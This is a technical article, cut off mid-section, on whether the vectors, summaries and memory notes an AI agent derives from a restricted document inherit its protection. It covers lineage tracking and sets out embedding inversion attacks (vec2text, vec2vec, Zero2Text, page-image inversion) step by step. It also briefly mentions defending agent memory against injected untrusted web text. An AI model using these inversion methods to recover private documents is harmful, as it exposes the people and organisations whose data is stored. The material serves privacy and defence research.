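# Whether the embeddings and memory entries an AI agent derives from a protected document inherit its protection

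## How an agent turns a document into vectors, summaries and notes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, reading documents, calling tools and acting on the results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and retains nothing between sessions. Agents therefore store material outside the model and put parts of it back into the model's input (the prompt) when a task requires them. Much of this material comes from documents the agent has read. It includes text, such as summaries and lists of facts, and long lists of numbers that let software search for passages by meaning.

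Organisations restrict many of the documents that agents read. A company may let only two people open a salary memo, or may have to delete a customer's file by a certain date. These rules cover the document, but it is often unclear whether they also cover what an agent makes from it. A *source document* is a restricted document that the agent received or read, and a *derived entry* is anything the agent makes from a source document and stores. A *restriction* is one rule attached to a document, and a document's *protection* is the set of its restrictions.

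### From document to vector index

A company memo, D, that sets next year's salaries might be 2,000 tokens long. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, roughly three quarters of an English word. A single list of numbers for the whole memo would blur its topics together, so the software first splits it into chunks. OpenAI's developer guide to its document search service, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens of overlap between consecutive chunks. At those settings, D yields four chunks, and each of the middle 1,200 tokens appears in two of them. A sentence about Bob's pay can therefore appear in two chunks before the agent writes anything. Other systems use smaller chunks. The experiments in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used chunks of 80 to 140 tokens with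 no overlap.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an *embedding*, or vector, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The list is the same length however long the chunk is. It had 384 numbers in the experiments just mentioned and 256 in an older OpenAI file search tool. The numbers are meaningless to a human reader, but an attacker with the right software can reconstruct text from them, which is known as inversion. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a paper on erasing agent memory, notes that text can largely be recovered this way.

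The embeddings go into a *vector index*, which stores them and finds those nearest to a query. A small index can compare the query with every vector. A large one usually links each vector to its near neighbours and follows the links, which is much faster but can miss a match. The system typically stores the chunk's text and file name alongside the vector, because the vector only serves to find the passage and the language model reads the text.

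To search, the software embeds the user's question with the same embedding model and looks for the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and |a| is the length of the vector a. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the embedding of the question "What will Bob earn next year?" was (0.8, 0.6). Three invented passages might then compare with it as follows.

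| Passage | Vector | Sum of products | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's salary rises to 74,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 | 0.96 |
| The company pays salaries on the 25th | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 | 0.80 |
| The canteen closes at three | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.48 − 0.48 | 0 |

All the vectors in the example have length 1, so the division changes nothing. For vectors of other lengths, it removes the effect of length. The vector (3, 4) is five times as long as (0.6, 0.8) but points the same way, so its similarity to the question is also 0.96.

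Matching by direction lets a question retrieve a passage that shares no words with it. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969, which shares none of its words, and 28% against a sentence about a delicious moon cake, which shares several. Someone can therefore draw out a restricted document's content without knowing its wording or even that the document exists.

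The software returns the few best matches. The OpenAI service returns 10 by default and allows up to 50, while the experiments with small chunks returned between 2 and 5. The software then puts the text of these matches into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from both. This step is called *retrieval*, and the whole process is called retrieval-augmented generation.

### The memory loop

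So far, everything in the prompt except the question is D's own wording. Agents also keep *memory entries*, which are texts the model wrote for use in later sessions. Ameur and colleagues describe the loop that produces them. When new material arrives, such as a user's message, a tool's output or a chunk of a document, the software searches the memory for related entries and shows them to the model along with the new material and a few recent messages. The model then writes new entries, such as a summary of the session or a list of facts. The software embeds and indexes these, and later searches bring them back into new prompts. Because the model writes new entries partly from old ones, a detail of D can pass into an entry written months later, in a session where nobody opened D.

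*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) described a memory system of the same name for conversations. The model extracted candidate facts from a prompt containing a running summary of the whole conversation, the ten preceding messages and the latest exchange. For each fact, the system retrieved the ten most similar stored memories, and the model chose whether to add the fact, use it to update an old memory, delete an old memory that the fact contradicted, or do nothing. An update could add a detail from one document to an entry that came from another. In April 2026, the company behind Mem0 replaced this step with a single model call that only adds memories and, according to the company, overwrites none.

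An agent can accumulate many derived memory entries. Ameur and colleagues replayed 128 sessions of long two-person conversations, totaling 2,795 turns. For each session, the software retrieved the three most similar earlier entries, and the model wrote a summary and up to eight facts. This produced 967 derived entries, or between seven and eight per session on average.

Many agents also rewrite their memory in the background. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes an open-source agent that keeps its memory in plain text files. The model writes daily notes, and a scheduled process called dreaming adds the items that have proved useful to a long-term file. OpenClaw then splits both kinds of file into chunks of 400 tokens, with 80 tokens of overlap, and indexes them. A figure from D that enters a daily note may therefore end up in that note, in the long-term file and in the vectors of both.

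Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar process for agents that developers build on its Claude models. A dream takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. It leaves the old store unchanged, so both exist until somebody deletes one. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming also combines what several agents have learned. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that several agents can share a store. A fact that one agent took from a document can therefore reach another agent that never had access to the document.

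Some systems block one of the ways in which stored memories produce new ones. OpenClaw marks any text that entered the prompt from memory and does not extract it again, so recalling an entry does not create duplicates. Its background process still writes long-term entries from daily notes.

### What a restriction can govern

A document can carry restrictions of several kinds, and one document often carries more than one:

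- who may read it, as when only two people may open a salary memo;
- to whom a reader may disclose it, as when a lawyer may read a client's file but may not show it to the other side;
- what anyone may use it for, as when a hospital may use a patient's record for treatment and not for advertising;
- how long an organisation may keep it;
- a duty to preserve it, as when a lawsuit obliges a company to hold on to papers that it would otherwise destroy.

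A rule on reading determines who may open a file, while a rule on disclosure determines what those people may do afterwards with what they learned. An agent blurs this distinction because it can read a document with one person's permission and use it to answer another person's question a week later. Restrictions on use can also weaken. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on what agents retain between sessions, lists among the common failures a permission given for one purpose that silently comes to cover another. Retention limits and preservation duties conflict, since the first set the latest date by which a document must be deleted and the second forbid deleting it.

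Deployed products do not treat all these kinds alike. Microsoft builds an organisation-wide vector index from the files in its SharePoint document service so that its Copilot assistant can search them, and it shows a result only to a user who already has access to the file. Copilot also has a memory feature, still in preview, and Microsoft says that administrators' retention policies do not apply to it. A policy that deletes chats after three months therefore leaves in place what Copilot remembered from them. When a user deletes a chat by hand, the saved memories that came from it also remain, but details that Copilot inferred from the chat history disappear within seven days once the user has deleted every chat in which the information came up.

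Part of the reason is that most memory systems have no place to put a restriction. Ding and colleagues say a well-governed record would contain its content and seven other fields, including who authorised its use, which users and tasks it is for, and which sources it came from. They find that most systems explicitly represent only the content. Research is similarly uneven, with 269 of the 435 works dealing with retrieval and 66 with forgetting. A developer can have the agent write the restriction into the note itself, as a sentence for the model to read next time. But OpenClaw warns its users that a memory can record such conditions without enforcing them, and advises using access settings and isolated environments when a rule must be enforced.

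### The running example

We use one example throughout. Alice works with an agent that has the kind of memory described above. She and Hana may open salary memo D, which the company must delete by 30 June. Alice and Omar may open budget sheet B. In the first session, Alice gives the agent D, and the agent stores three items derived from it. In a later session, the agent retrieves one of these items, the summary, reads it alongside B, and writes a planning note.

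| Entry | What it is | What the agent made it from |
|---|---|---|
| v | the embedding of one chunk of D | D |
| s | a summary of the memo | D |
| f | the fact "Bob's salary rises to 74,000" | D |
| n | a planning note | s and B |

The software also embeds s, f and n, so each has its own vector. The example doesn't name these vectors. It also leaves out the chunk's text, which the store keeps next to v, because that text is just a piece of D. Only Alice may read both documents. Hana may read only D, and Omar may read only B. The model did not have D in its prompt when it wrote n, so anything n contains from the memo came through s.

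D has two restrictions, the list of readers and the date of deletion, and each might apply to any of the four entries v, s, f and n, which leaves eight questions to settle. For example, may a search that Omar runs use v? May Omar read n, which draws on a budget that he is allowed to see and on salaries that he is not? May the agent still hold f on 1 July, after the memo has been deleted? One proposal, the inheritance rule, would settle all eight by making every derived entry at least as restricted as each of its sources.

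## When a stored entry counts as derived from a document

The inheritance rule covers derived entries, so applying it requires deciding which entries are derived. The embedding v, the summary s and the fact f are clearly derived, because the agent made them from D alone. The planning note n is harder to classify, because the model wrote it without D in its prompt. A working agent also stores many entries that are less closely connected to the memo.

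*PROV-DM*, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording where data comes from, counts three things as derivation: transforming one item into another, updating an item, and constructing a new item based on an existing one. The older item must have influenced the new one, so merely using it in the process is not enough. For example, a painting does not derive from paint that the painter mixed but never applied to the canvas. The standard does not specify how to establish that one item influenced another.

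### Three tests

People who call an entry derived may be applying any of three tests:

- *cause*: the writer saw the document, or something made from it, when it wrote the entry;
- *content*: the entry states or reveals what the document says;
- *reference*: the entry is about the document.

These tests need different evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, makes a similar division. A reader can establish that one text supports another by comparing them, without knowing how either came about. Establishing that a document caused an entry usually requires rerunning the agent without the document to see whether the entry changes. The software can log whether the agent used the document.

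The cause test has a strict version and a loose one, in which seeing the document is enough. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) defines the strict version for database queries: part of the output depends on part of the input if changing that input may change the output. In one example, a query computes the average molecular weight of the proteins in each chemical reaction. The answer depends on the weights, but also on the ID codes that link proteins to reactions, even though no code appears in it, because a different code would bring a different protein into the average. Cheney and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest correct set of dependencies, so their software may list inputs that made no difference. A language model is far harder to analyse than a database query, which leaves only the loose version.

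Under the loose version, n counts as derived from D, because the model saw s, which came from D, and so D is in n's history. Klyne, writing to the W3C group that worked on the standard, pointed out that "somewhere in its history" is transitive, while "materially affected by" is not. Suppose n took only its layout from s, and the model would have laid out a summary of any memo the same way. Then D affected s and s affected n, but D did not affect n.

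### Four hard cases

| Entry | Did the writer see D? | Does it reveal what D says? | Is it about D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice has lunch with Omar on Thursday", written while D was in the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| "Bob will earn 74,000 next year", written from a message Bob sent | No | Yes | No |
| "Memo D exists and is confidential", written from a folder listing | No | No | Yes |
| "The pay rises start on 1 February", written with both D and a staff notice in the prompt, each of which gives the date | Yes | Yes | No |

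The lunch note passes the loose cause test only because D was in the prompt. It probably fails the strict test, but nobody can be sure from reading the note. If it had suggested a celebratory lunch for Bob, the pay rise might well have been the reason, and Omar might guess that.

Bob's message creates the opposite problem. If the company deleted D and everything the agent wrote after seeing it, this note would remain, and a colleague who read it would learn the figure in the memo.

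The third entry reveals nothing from the memo's text, and the model could have written it without opening the file. It matters only if the memo's existence is secret. A title can also give the contents away. A note that a memo called "Closure of the Leeds office" exists and is confidential would also pass the content test.

In the fourth case, the staff notice alone would have been enough. Database researchers have a way of calculating with such alternatives. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (Grädel and Tannen, 2017) includes a scheme that gives each item a level: public, confidential, secret or top secret. If either of two items is enough to establish a fact, the fact takes the lower of their levels, and if both are needed, it takes the higher. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) gives the general pattern, in which one operation combines items used together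 and another combines alternatives.

Suppose D is secret, budget sheet B is confidential and the staff notice is public. An entry reads "The pay rises start a month after the new budget does". The reader could establish this from D and B, or from the notice and B, so its level is

min( max(secret, confidential), max(public, confidential) ) = min(secret, confidential) = confidential.

The calculation works for databases because the query determines which items are alternatives and which are needed together. A log of an agent's prompts shows only that all three documents were present, not which were alternatives or which were needed together.

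### The sound rule and the attributed rule

A system that logs the model's inputs can record *lineage*, meaning which earlier items each entry came from. An entry's parents are the items it came from directly. Ameur and colleagues compare two ways of choosing them.

Under the *sound rule*, an entry's parents are everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry, whether or not the model used it. Applying this rule requires access to the prompt but no knowledge of how the model works. Under the *attributed rule*, the parents are only the items that some scoring method selects. In the experiments, these were the three items whose embeddings were closest to the new entry's. The sound rule produced far longer lists, averaging 24.8 parents per entry.

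The sound rule makes D a parent of the lunch note. The attributed rule usually would not, since a note about lunch is unlikely to be close to a salary memo. But the attributed rule always selects three items, so D would still be a parent if the prompt held only three.

The attributed rule does worse with long summaries. It in effect applies a rough content test to items that have already passed the cause test, and this test can miss a single figure. An embedding mostly reflects a text's main topics, so a summary of a two-hour meeting may contain Bob's salary without being especially close to the chunk that the figure came from. In the experiments, the attributed rule missed messages that the model had included in summaries and left the topics of 3 of 35 forgotten secrets readable, while the sound rule left none.

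### The context-confinement lemma

Ameur and colleagues also prove that, under stated assumptions, the sound rule catches every entry that a document could have influenced. The proof uses D's *lineage closure*, Cl(D), which is D and everything derived from it, directly or through other entries. In the running example, the closure contains D, v, s, f and n, along with the vectors of the three texts. If the system follows the sound rule, the closure also contains the lunch note.

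The lemma treats the model as a function that produces an entry e:

e = W(c, θ, ω)

Here c is the context, θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed), and ω is the random choices the model makes while generating text. If the sources are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, then the contents of all the items outside Cl(D) together depend only on the other sources, θ and ω, and someone who read them all would learn nothing about D.

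The proof is by induction on the order in which the items were created. For any item outside the closure, we assume that all earlier items outside it are independent of D. If the item is a source, it is independent of D by assumption. If it is a derived entry, none of its parents are in the closure, because otherwise the entry would be too. By the sound rule, its context consisted of exactly those parents, which are all independent of D. The weights and the random choices don't depend on D either, so the entry doesn't.

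The proof guarantees that everything outside the closure is free of D's influence, but an entry inside it may be free of that influence too, as the lunch note shows. Under the attributed rule, the proof fails at its last step, because an item that the rule did not select was still in the context and could have supplied a detail.

Ameur and colleagues name three limits that no storage system can remove. The first is information already in the model's weights. If the training data included the company's pay scales, the model could write Bob's salary into an entry without processing D. The second is information that other sources also contain, such as Bob's message. The third is any copy that left the system earlier. If Alice emailed the summary to Hana in May, changing the agent's memory in June won't affect that email.

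The second limit is likely to matter most in a company, where documents constantly repeat one another and the independence assumption rarely holds. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, illustrate it with Ada and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer reveals something about Ada's health because the two are related. If Ada stayed out of the survey, she would have no answer to affect the results, but they could still contain information about her, so recording causes precisely doesn't help here.

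The proof also has a smaller gap because it takes the contents of each prompt as given. In practice, a search chooses them by ranking D's vectors against others. D's absence from the results for "redundancies" is therefore weak evidence that the memo contains little about redundancies.

### What a system has to log

To apply the sound rule, a system needs a stable identifier for every item, a record of which items entered each prompt, and a list of parents for each new entry. Ameur and colleagues added these to the Mem0 memory system in about 140 lines of code. Their wrapper stores each incoming message as a source and starts a list. It adds to the list every memory that Mem0 retrieves while handling the message, and the ten earlier messages if Mem0 shows them to the model. Every memory that Mem0 then adds or changes gets the whole list as its parents. If a tool reads the memory by another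 route, the list omits what it reads, and the lemma no longer applies.

Models give incomplete lists of their own sources, although relying on those lists would be simpler. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories that models had written from long conversations against the passages the models had cited. They then added up to 12 passages found by keyword search earlier in the conversation, which supported nearly 60% of the memories that the cited passages had not. The model may not have used the matching passages, so this is not an exact measure of how many sources the citations missed. Even so, a restriction passed on only through the model's citations would often be lost. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping an entry's source and history in system records that the writing model cannot change, and basing decisions on those records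 alone.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a fuller design. Each entry carries:

- its text, an identifier and the name of whoever wrote it (a user, an agent, a tool or an outside party);
- a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the original data and another of the prompt;
- a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external);
- its parents, with a weight from 0 to 1 for each;
- the time of writing and a cryptographic signature over everything else.

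Altering the list of parents invalidates the signature. A separate log keeps a fingerprint of every entry, and deleting an entry adds a marker to the log without removing anything from it. Writing an entry this way took about 0.2 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of the time a model call takes.

An item is a parent if it was in the context, as under the sound rule. Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to weight it. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second language model can judge how much each parent influenced the text, or the system can measure how much attention the writing model paid to it, which requires access to the model's internals. An entry then takes the worst trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

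trust(e) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of e and w(p, e) > τ }

When weights are below 1, a source can be lost over a long chain of rewrites. In one test, the judge's scores were scripted to start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each rewrite, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the external label was gone by the fifth rewrite.

Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage to stop text from untrusted web pages from triggering actions such as payments, not to keep secrets. The same graph could carry D's restrictions, but the threshold would be risky. Bob's salary might be one number in a two-page note, and a judge could reasonably give D a weight of 0.05 even though that number is all that matters. The default would also have to change, because MemLineage treats an entry as trusted when no parent exceeds the threshold, and for secrecy that would mean unrestricted. Weights also can't account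 for a parent that the system failed to record. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, when an agent used untrusted material to write an entry with no recorded parents, the default settings allowed the resulting action. A stricter setting blocked it, but also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had entered directly.

### What each test is good for

Laws define derived material in their own ways, but someone running a system can use each test for a different job. The loose version of the cause test is best for finding entries that might need D's restrictions, because software can apply it without reading the entries and it is guaranteed not to miss any. It suits deletion and default permissions, where missing an entry is worse than including an unnecessary one, such as the lunch note.

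The reference test is useful when a document's existence is secret, or when the document is gone but notes still point to it. After 30 June, an entry reading "see memo D for salaries" points the agent to a file that no longer exists. But mentioning D is a poor reason to restrict an entry as tightly as D.

The content test can identify harmless entries on the list, such as the lunch note, and find others that lineage misses, such as the note from Bob's message. It needs a different standard from the one Liu and Zhao use. They count a memory as supported only if the conversation supports every claim in it, whereas a memory leaks D if even one claim reveals something in the memo. The test also requires judgement, and models are unreliable judges. Those that Liu and Zhao tested accepted between 59% and 89% of unsupported memories. Because v is a list of numbers with no claims to check, applying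 the content test to it means finding out how much of the memo someone could reconstruct from it.

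## How much of a text can be rebuilt from its vectors

*Inversion* means reconstructing a text, or facts about it, from its embedding. It matters when someone obtains vectors without the text they came from. This can happen when an organisation rents its vector database from another company but keeps the documents on its own servers, when a backup holds only the index, or when vectors stay on disk after the software has deleted an entry. A thief who copies the agent's whole store doesn't need inversion, because the store keeps each chunk's text next to its vector. Whether D's restrictions should cover v when v is held without the text depends partly on how much of the memo v reveals.

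### Four degrees of recovery

Suppose the original text reads "Bob's salary rises to 74,000 in February". An attacker might recover it to any of four degrees.

| Degree | What the attacker ends up with | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | "Bob's salary rises to 74,000 in February" | Share of texts recovered exactly |
| Approximate wording | "Bob's salary rises to 47,000 in February" | Overlap of words and phrases |
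| Named facts | "Bob", "74,000" | Share of names and numbers recovered |
| Topic | "Something about staff pay" | Share of texts given a correct label |

A few facts can be at least as useful to an attacker as approximate wording. A reconstruction that gives Bob's salary as 47,000 instead of 74,000 has six of the seven words right but the salary wrong. Recovering only "Bob" and "74,000" would reveal what the memo's restriction protects, even though most of the sentence is missing.

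Most experiments measure how much the reconstruction's wording overlaps with the original's, on a scale from 0 to 100. *BLEU* counts how many runs of one to four words the two texts have in common. *Token F1* ignores word order and combines the share of the original's words that the attacker recovered with the share of recovered words that are correct. Neither score gives extra weight to a name or a salary.

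### How vec2text works

Most later work builds on vec2text, a method that Morris and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). The attacker needs the stolen vectors and a way to run the same embedding model on other texts. They embed millions of public texts, which gives them pairs of text and vector, and train two language models on the pairs. The attack on a stolen vector v then runs as follows:

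1. The first model reads v and writes a guess, g₁.
2. The attacker embeds the guess, which gives E(g₁).
3. The second model, the corrector, reads v, E(g₁), the difference between them and the words of g₁, and writes a better guess, g₂.
4. The attacker embeds g₂ and repeats the correction, usually until the guesses stop getting closer to v.

Each round of correction therefore computes

g₍ₖ₊₁₎ = C( v, E(gₖ), v − E(gₖ), gₖ )

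where C is the corrector. The method works because an attacker can check a guess without having the original. If a guess is right, its embedding matches v. If it is slightly wrong, its embedding lands close by, and the corrector has learned from the training pairs which changes of wording go with which differences.

Correction accounts for nearly all of the method's success. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2023 experiments and compared the results. The target was GTR, an open embedding model that produces 768 numbers per text, and the texts were 32 tokens long. In 2023, the first guess was never exactly right, though it had a token F1 of 67. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41% of the texts exactly, and also keeping several candidate guesses in each round raised this to 92%. Seputis and colleagues got 94% with the same trained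 models.

Those conditions favoured the attacker, because the test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts and were the same length. The best attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial model of the time, recovered 61% of 32-token texts exactly.

### Newer commercial models

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran the vec2text attack on GTR and on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained the attack on 8.8 million short web passages. For the OpenAI model, training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a small company could afford.

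They then tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. The health-related texts were prompts that people might type into a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "patient". A language model wrote the paraphrases, one for each general instruction. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

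| Category | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The attack recovered roughly 380 of the 800 health prompts from the OpenAI vectors. Many such prompts open with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete easily, so the figure is little evidence of how well the attack would recover patient records. Code was the hardest to recover in every case. It depends on exact punctuation and breaks into tokens differently from prose, but Elaasar and Lopes did not test which of these differences mattered.

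The GTR figures are lower than the 92% from 2023, mainly because the attack used less computation and the texts were less familiar. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one guess in each. More rounds and more candidates would probably recover more, so the figures in the table aren't an upper limit. They also come from a single training run per model, so small differences between models are unreliable.

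Reconstructions that were not exact still resembled the originals. On a measure that compares the meanings of words in context, every category of prose scored above 87 out of 100 for all three models. The results are strong on exact text and approximate wording, but Elaasar and Lopes did not separately count how many names or numbers were recovered, and those matter most in a salary memo.

The closest evidence on meaningless strings comes from passwords. Seputis and colleagues embedded 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three strengths, then tried to recover them with the version of vec2text trained for text-embedding-ada-002. It recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, which can be 16 random characters. The version trained for GTR recovered none. An embedding can therefore preserve an arbitrary sequence of digits, at least when the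 sequence is the whole text, but a salary inside a long paragraph is harder to recover.

### An attacker who does not know the embedding model

Vec2text needs access to the embedding model that produced the vectors, and different models give the same text different vectors. A company might therefore hope to protect its index by keeping the model's name secret.

The name of the embedding model is hard to keep secret. The length of each vector rules out most candidates, and vendors publish the models they offer. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows that an attacker may not need the vectors to identify the model. The attacker sends a query to a search system and compares the documents it returns with those that each candidate model would return from the same collection. The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both sets divided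 by the number in either. If the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 4, the index is 2/4, and the attacker eliminates that candidate. Queries that are strings of random letters or commands such as "Short answer only" can separate the models well. The method requires a copy of the document collection, so it suits public archives better than a company's private files.

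Even an unidentified model offers limited protection, because an attacker can translate its vectors into those of a model they know. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented vec2vec, the first method to do this for whole texts without any matching pairs. It was trained on one set of vectors from the unknown model and another from a known model, with no text appearing in both. The method relies on the fact that any good embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, so the pattern of distances is similar across models even though the numbers differ.

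Vec2vec has a small network for each model that converts its vectors into a shared form, and another that converts them back. Training pushes these networks towards four goals:

- translated vectors should look like genuine ones, so that another network, trained to spot fakes, fails to tell them apart;
- a vector that goes into the shared form and back to its own model should return unchanged;
- a vector that goes to the other model and back should also return unchanged;
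- two texts should be about as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million vectors from each model and tested it on 20 pairings of five models. They translated a vector from one model to the other and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same text. It did in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pairing. The test texts came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages as the training texts.

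The translators did much worse on medical records. Between models built on different base networks, the nearest vector was the right one in 1% to 60% of cases. Jha and colleagues also tried to infer diagnoses by finding the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, nearest to each translated record. For the same pairs of models, at least one of the ten was correct in 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. An attacker who had the right model would have reached 76% to 100%.

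The researchers then applied an existing inversion method to the translated vectors of 50 internal emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. For the best pairing of models, another language model judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the email, which is a loose standard. For an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval", the attack produced a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement" with a garbled date. The attack recovered topics and the occasional name, but not the wording.

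The attacker also needs many vectors. With 50,000 from the unknown model, vec2vec placed 81% of texts correctly, but with 10,000 it placed only 1%. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, reduced the data and computing time needed. The method groups each set of vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, and fits what is essentially a rotation from one space to the other. With about 26,000 vectors from each model, it placed at least 96% of texts correctly for every pairing. It ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar tested it only on the familiar question dataset and did not go on to recover any text.

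A company-wide index easily contains 26,000 vectors, but one agent's memory may not. Ameur and colleagues replayed 128 sessions, which produced fewer than a thousand derived entries. If the attacker doesn't know the model and can't otherwise identify it, a small store is therefore better protected against translation than a large one.

Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues published in 2026, removes the need to train an inversion model. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, an off-the-shelf language model proposes candidate sentences. The attacker fits a linear map from their own embedding model to the target model, updates it during the attack, and uses it to help score the candidates and select the best. The attacker needs no leaked texts and no knowledge of the stolen vectors' subject matter, but must be able to send texts to the target model. Unlike vec2vec, which helps attackers who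 don't know the model, Zero2Text helps those who know it but lack the time or data for training.

### Long chunks and unfamiliar subjects

Results on texts of 60 to 80 characters, the length of one short sentence, may not carry over to v, the embedding of a much longer chunk. OpenAI's search service cuts documents into chunks of 800 tokens by default, and OpenClaw uses 400.

In the available tests, recovery falls steeply as the text gets longer. The table gives results for vec2text against text-embedding-ada-002 from the 2023 experiments and the replication by Seputis and colleagues.

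| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, repeated | Token F1, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| Web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 84.9 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 53.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 127 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 43.8 |
| News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 36.4 |

Only the web passages came from the dataset used in training, so some of the drop in recovery reflects unfamiliar material. But the Quora questions were also unfamiliar, and the attack recovered them almost perfectly, which suggests that length matters more. As texts get longer, exact recovery fails first. In a separate test on web passages averaging 81 tokens, the best attack recovered only 8% of them exactly but still reached a token F1 of 84. At 128 tokens, a third to a half of the words can still be recovered, but often in an order that makes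 little sense.

Longer texts are harder to rebuild partly because the attackers trained their models on shorter ones. Both inversion models that Seputis and colleagues tested did best at the length they were trained on, and the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens did badly on texts of 32 tokens. An attacker who wanted to rebuild 800-token chunks could train a model on chunks of that length, but none of the experiments described here did so, and it is uncertain how well it would work.

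A vector can take up more storage than the text it was made from, so size alone does not rule out rebuilding the text. A vector from text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 numbers, which take up 6,144 bytes at the usual four bytes each. An 800-token chunk is about 600 words, or some 3,600 bytes of plain English. But the embedding model learned to place similar texts together, not to preserve wording, so much of the vector may hold no information about the exact words.

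### Indexes of page images

A long page is much easier to recover when the index stores many vectors for it. Some newer search systems skip text extraction and embed a picture of each page, with one vector for every small square of the image. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack on such an index, which held about 1,240 vectors per page. The researchers trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from its vectors, then ran text recognition on the result.

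The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of what Liu and colleagues call sensitive tokens (numbers, acronyms and capitalised words). Some of this overlap is due to the vocabulary that pages of the same type share. Presenting the most similar public page would have recovered 23% of the words and 15% of the sensitive tokens. When the researchers used each redrawn page as a search query, the original ranked first among 19,252 pages in 98.4% of cases. They also correctly identified the embedding model from a pool of 13 every time, using the vectors of a single page.

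This experiment measured the recovery of named facts directly, and recovery was uneven. Liu and colleagues illustrate the results with part of one statistical table, in which the attack recovered 59 of 60 figures. The remaining cell should have read 58, but the redrawn page had −53. An attacker who saw only that page could not have told which figure was wrong. Redrawing the page several times and keeping what the versions share might help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

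The result depends heavily on the embedding model. The same attack on a second page-image model recovered only 8% of the words, fewer than an attacker would get by submitting a similar public page instead. Even so, 70% of the redrawn pages could still be matched to their originals. Liu and colleagues could not say which property of the second model caused the difference.

Liu and colleagues also tested two simple protections on the first model. Storing a page's vectors in random order cut word recovery to 8%, but another model recovered most of the order from the vectors. This raised word recovery to 23% and made it possible to identify the original page in 93.5% of cases. Merging similar vectors until a third of them remained also cut word recovery to 8%, and kept 99% of search quality. The researchers found no way around the merging, but they did not try to work out where the merged vectors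 belonged on the page.

### Adding noise

For ordinary text embeddings, the best-known defence is to add a small random number to each number in the vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues proposed this along with their attack. The random numbers usually follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.01.

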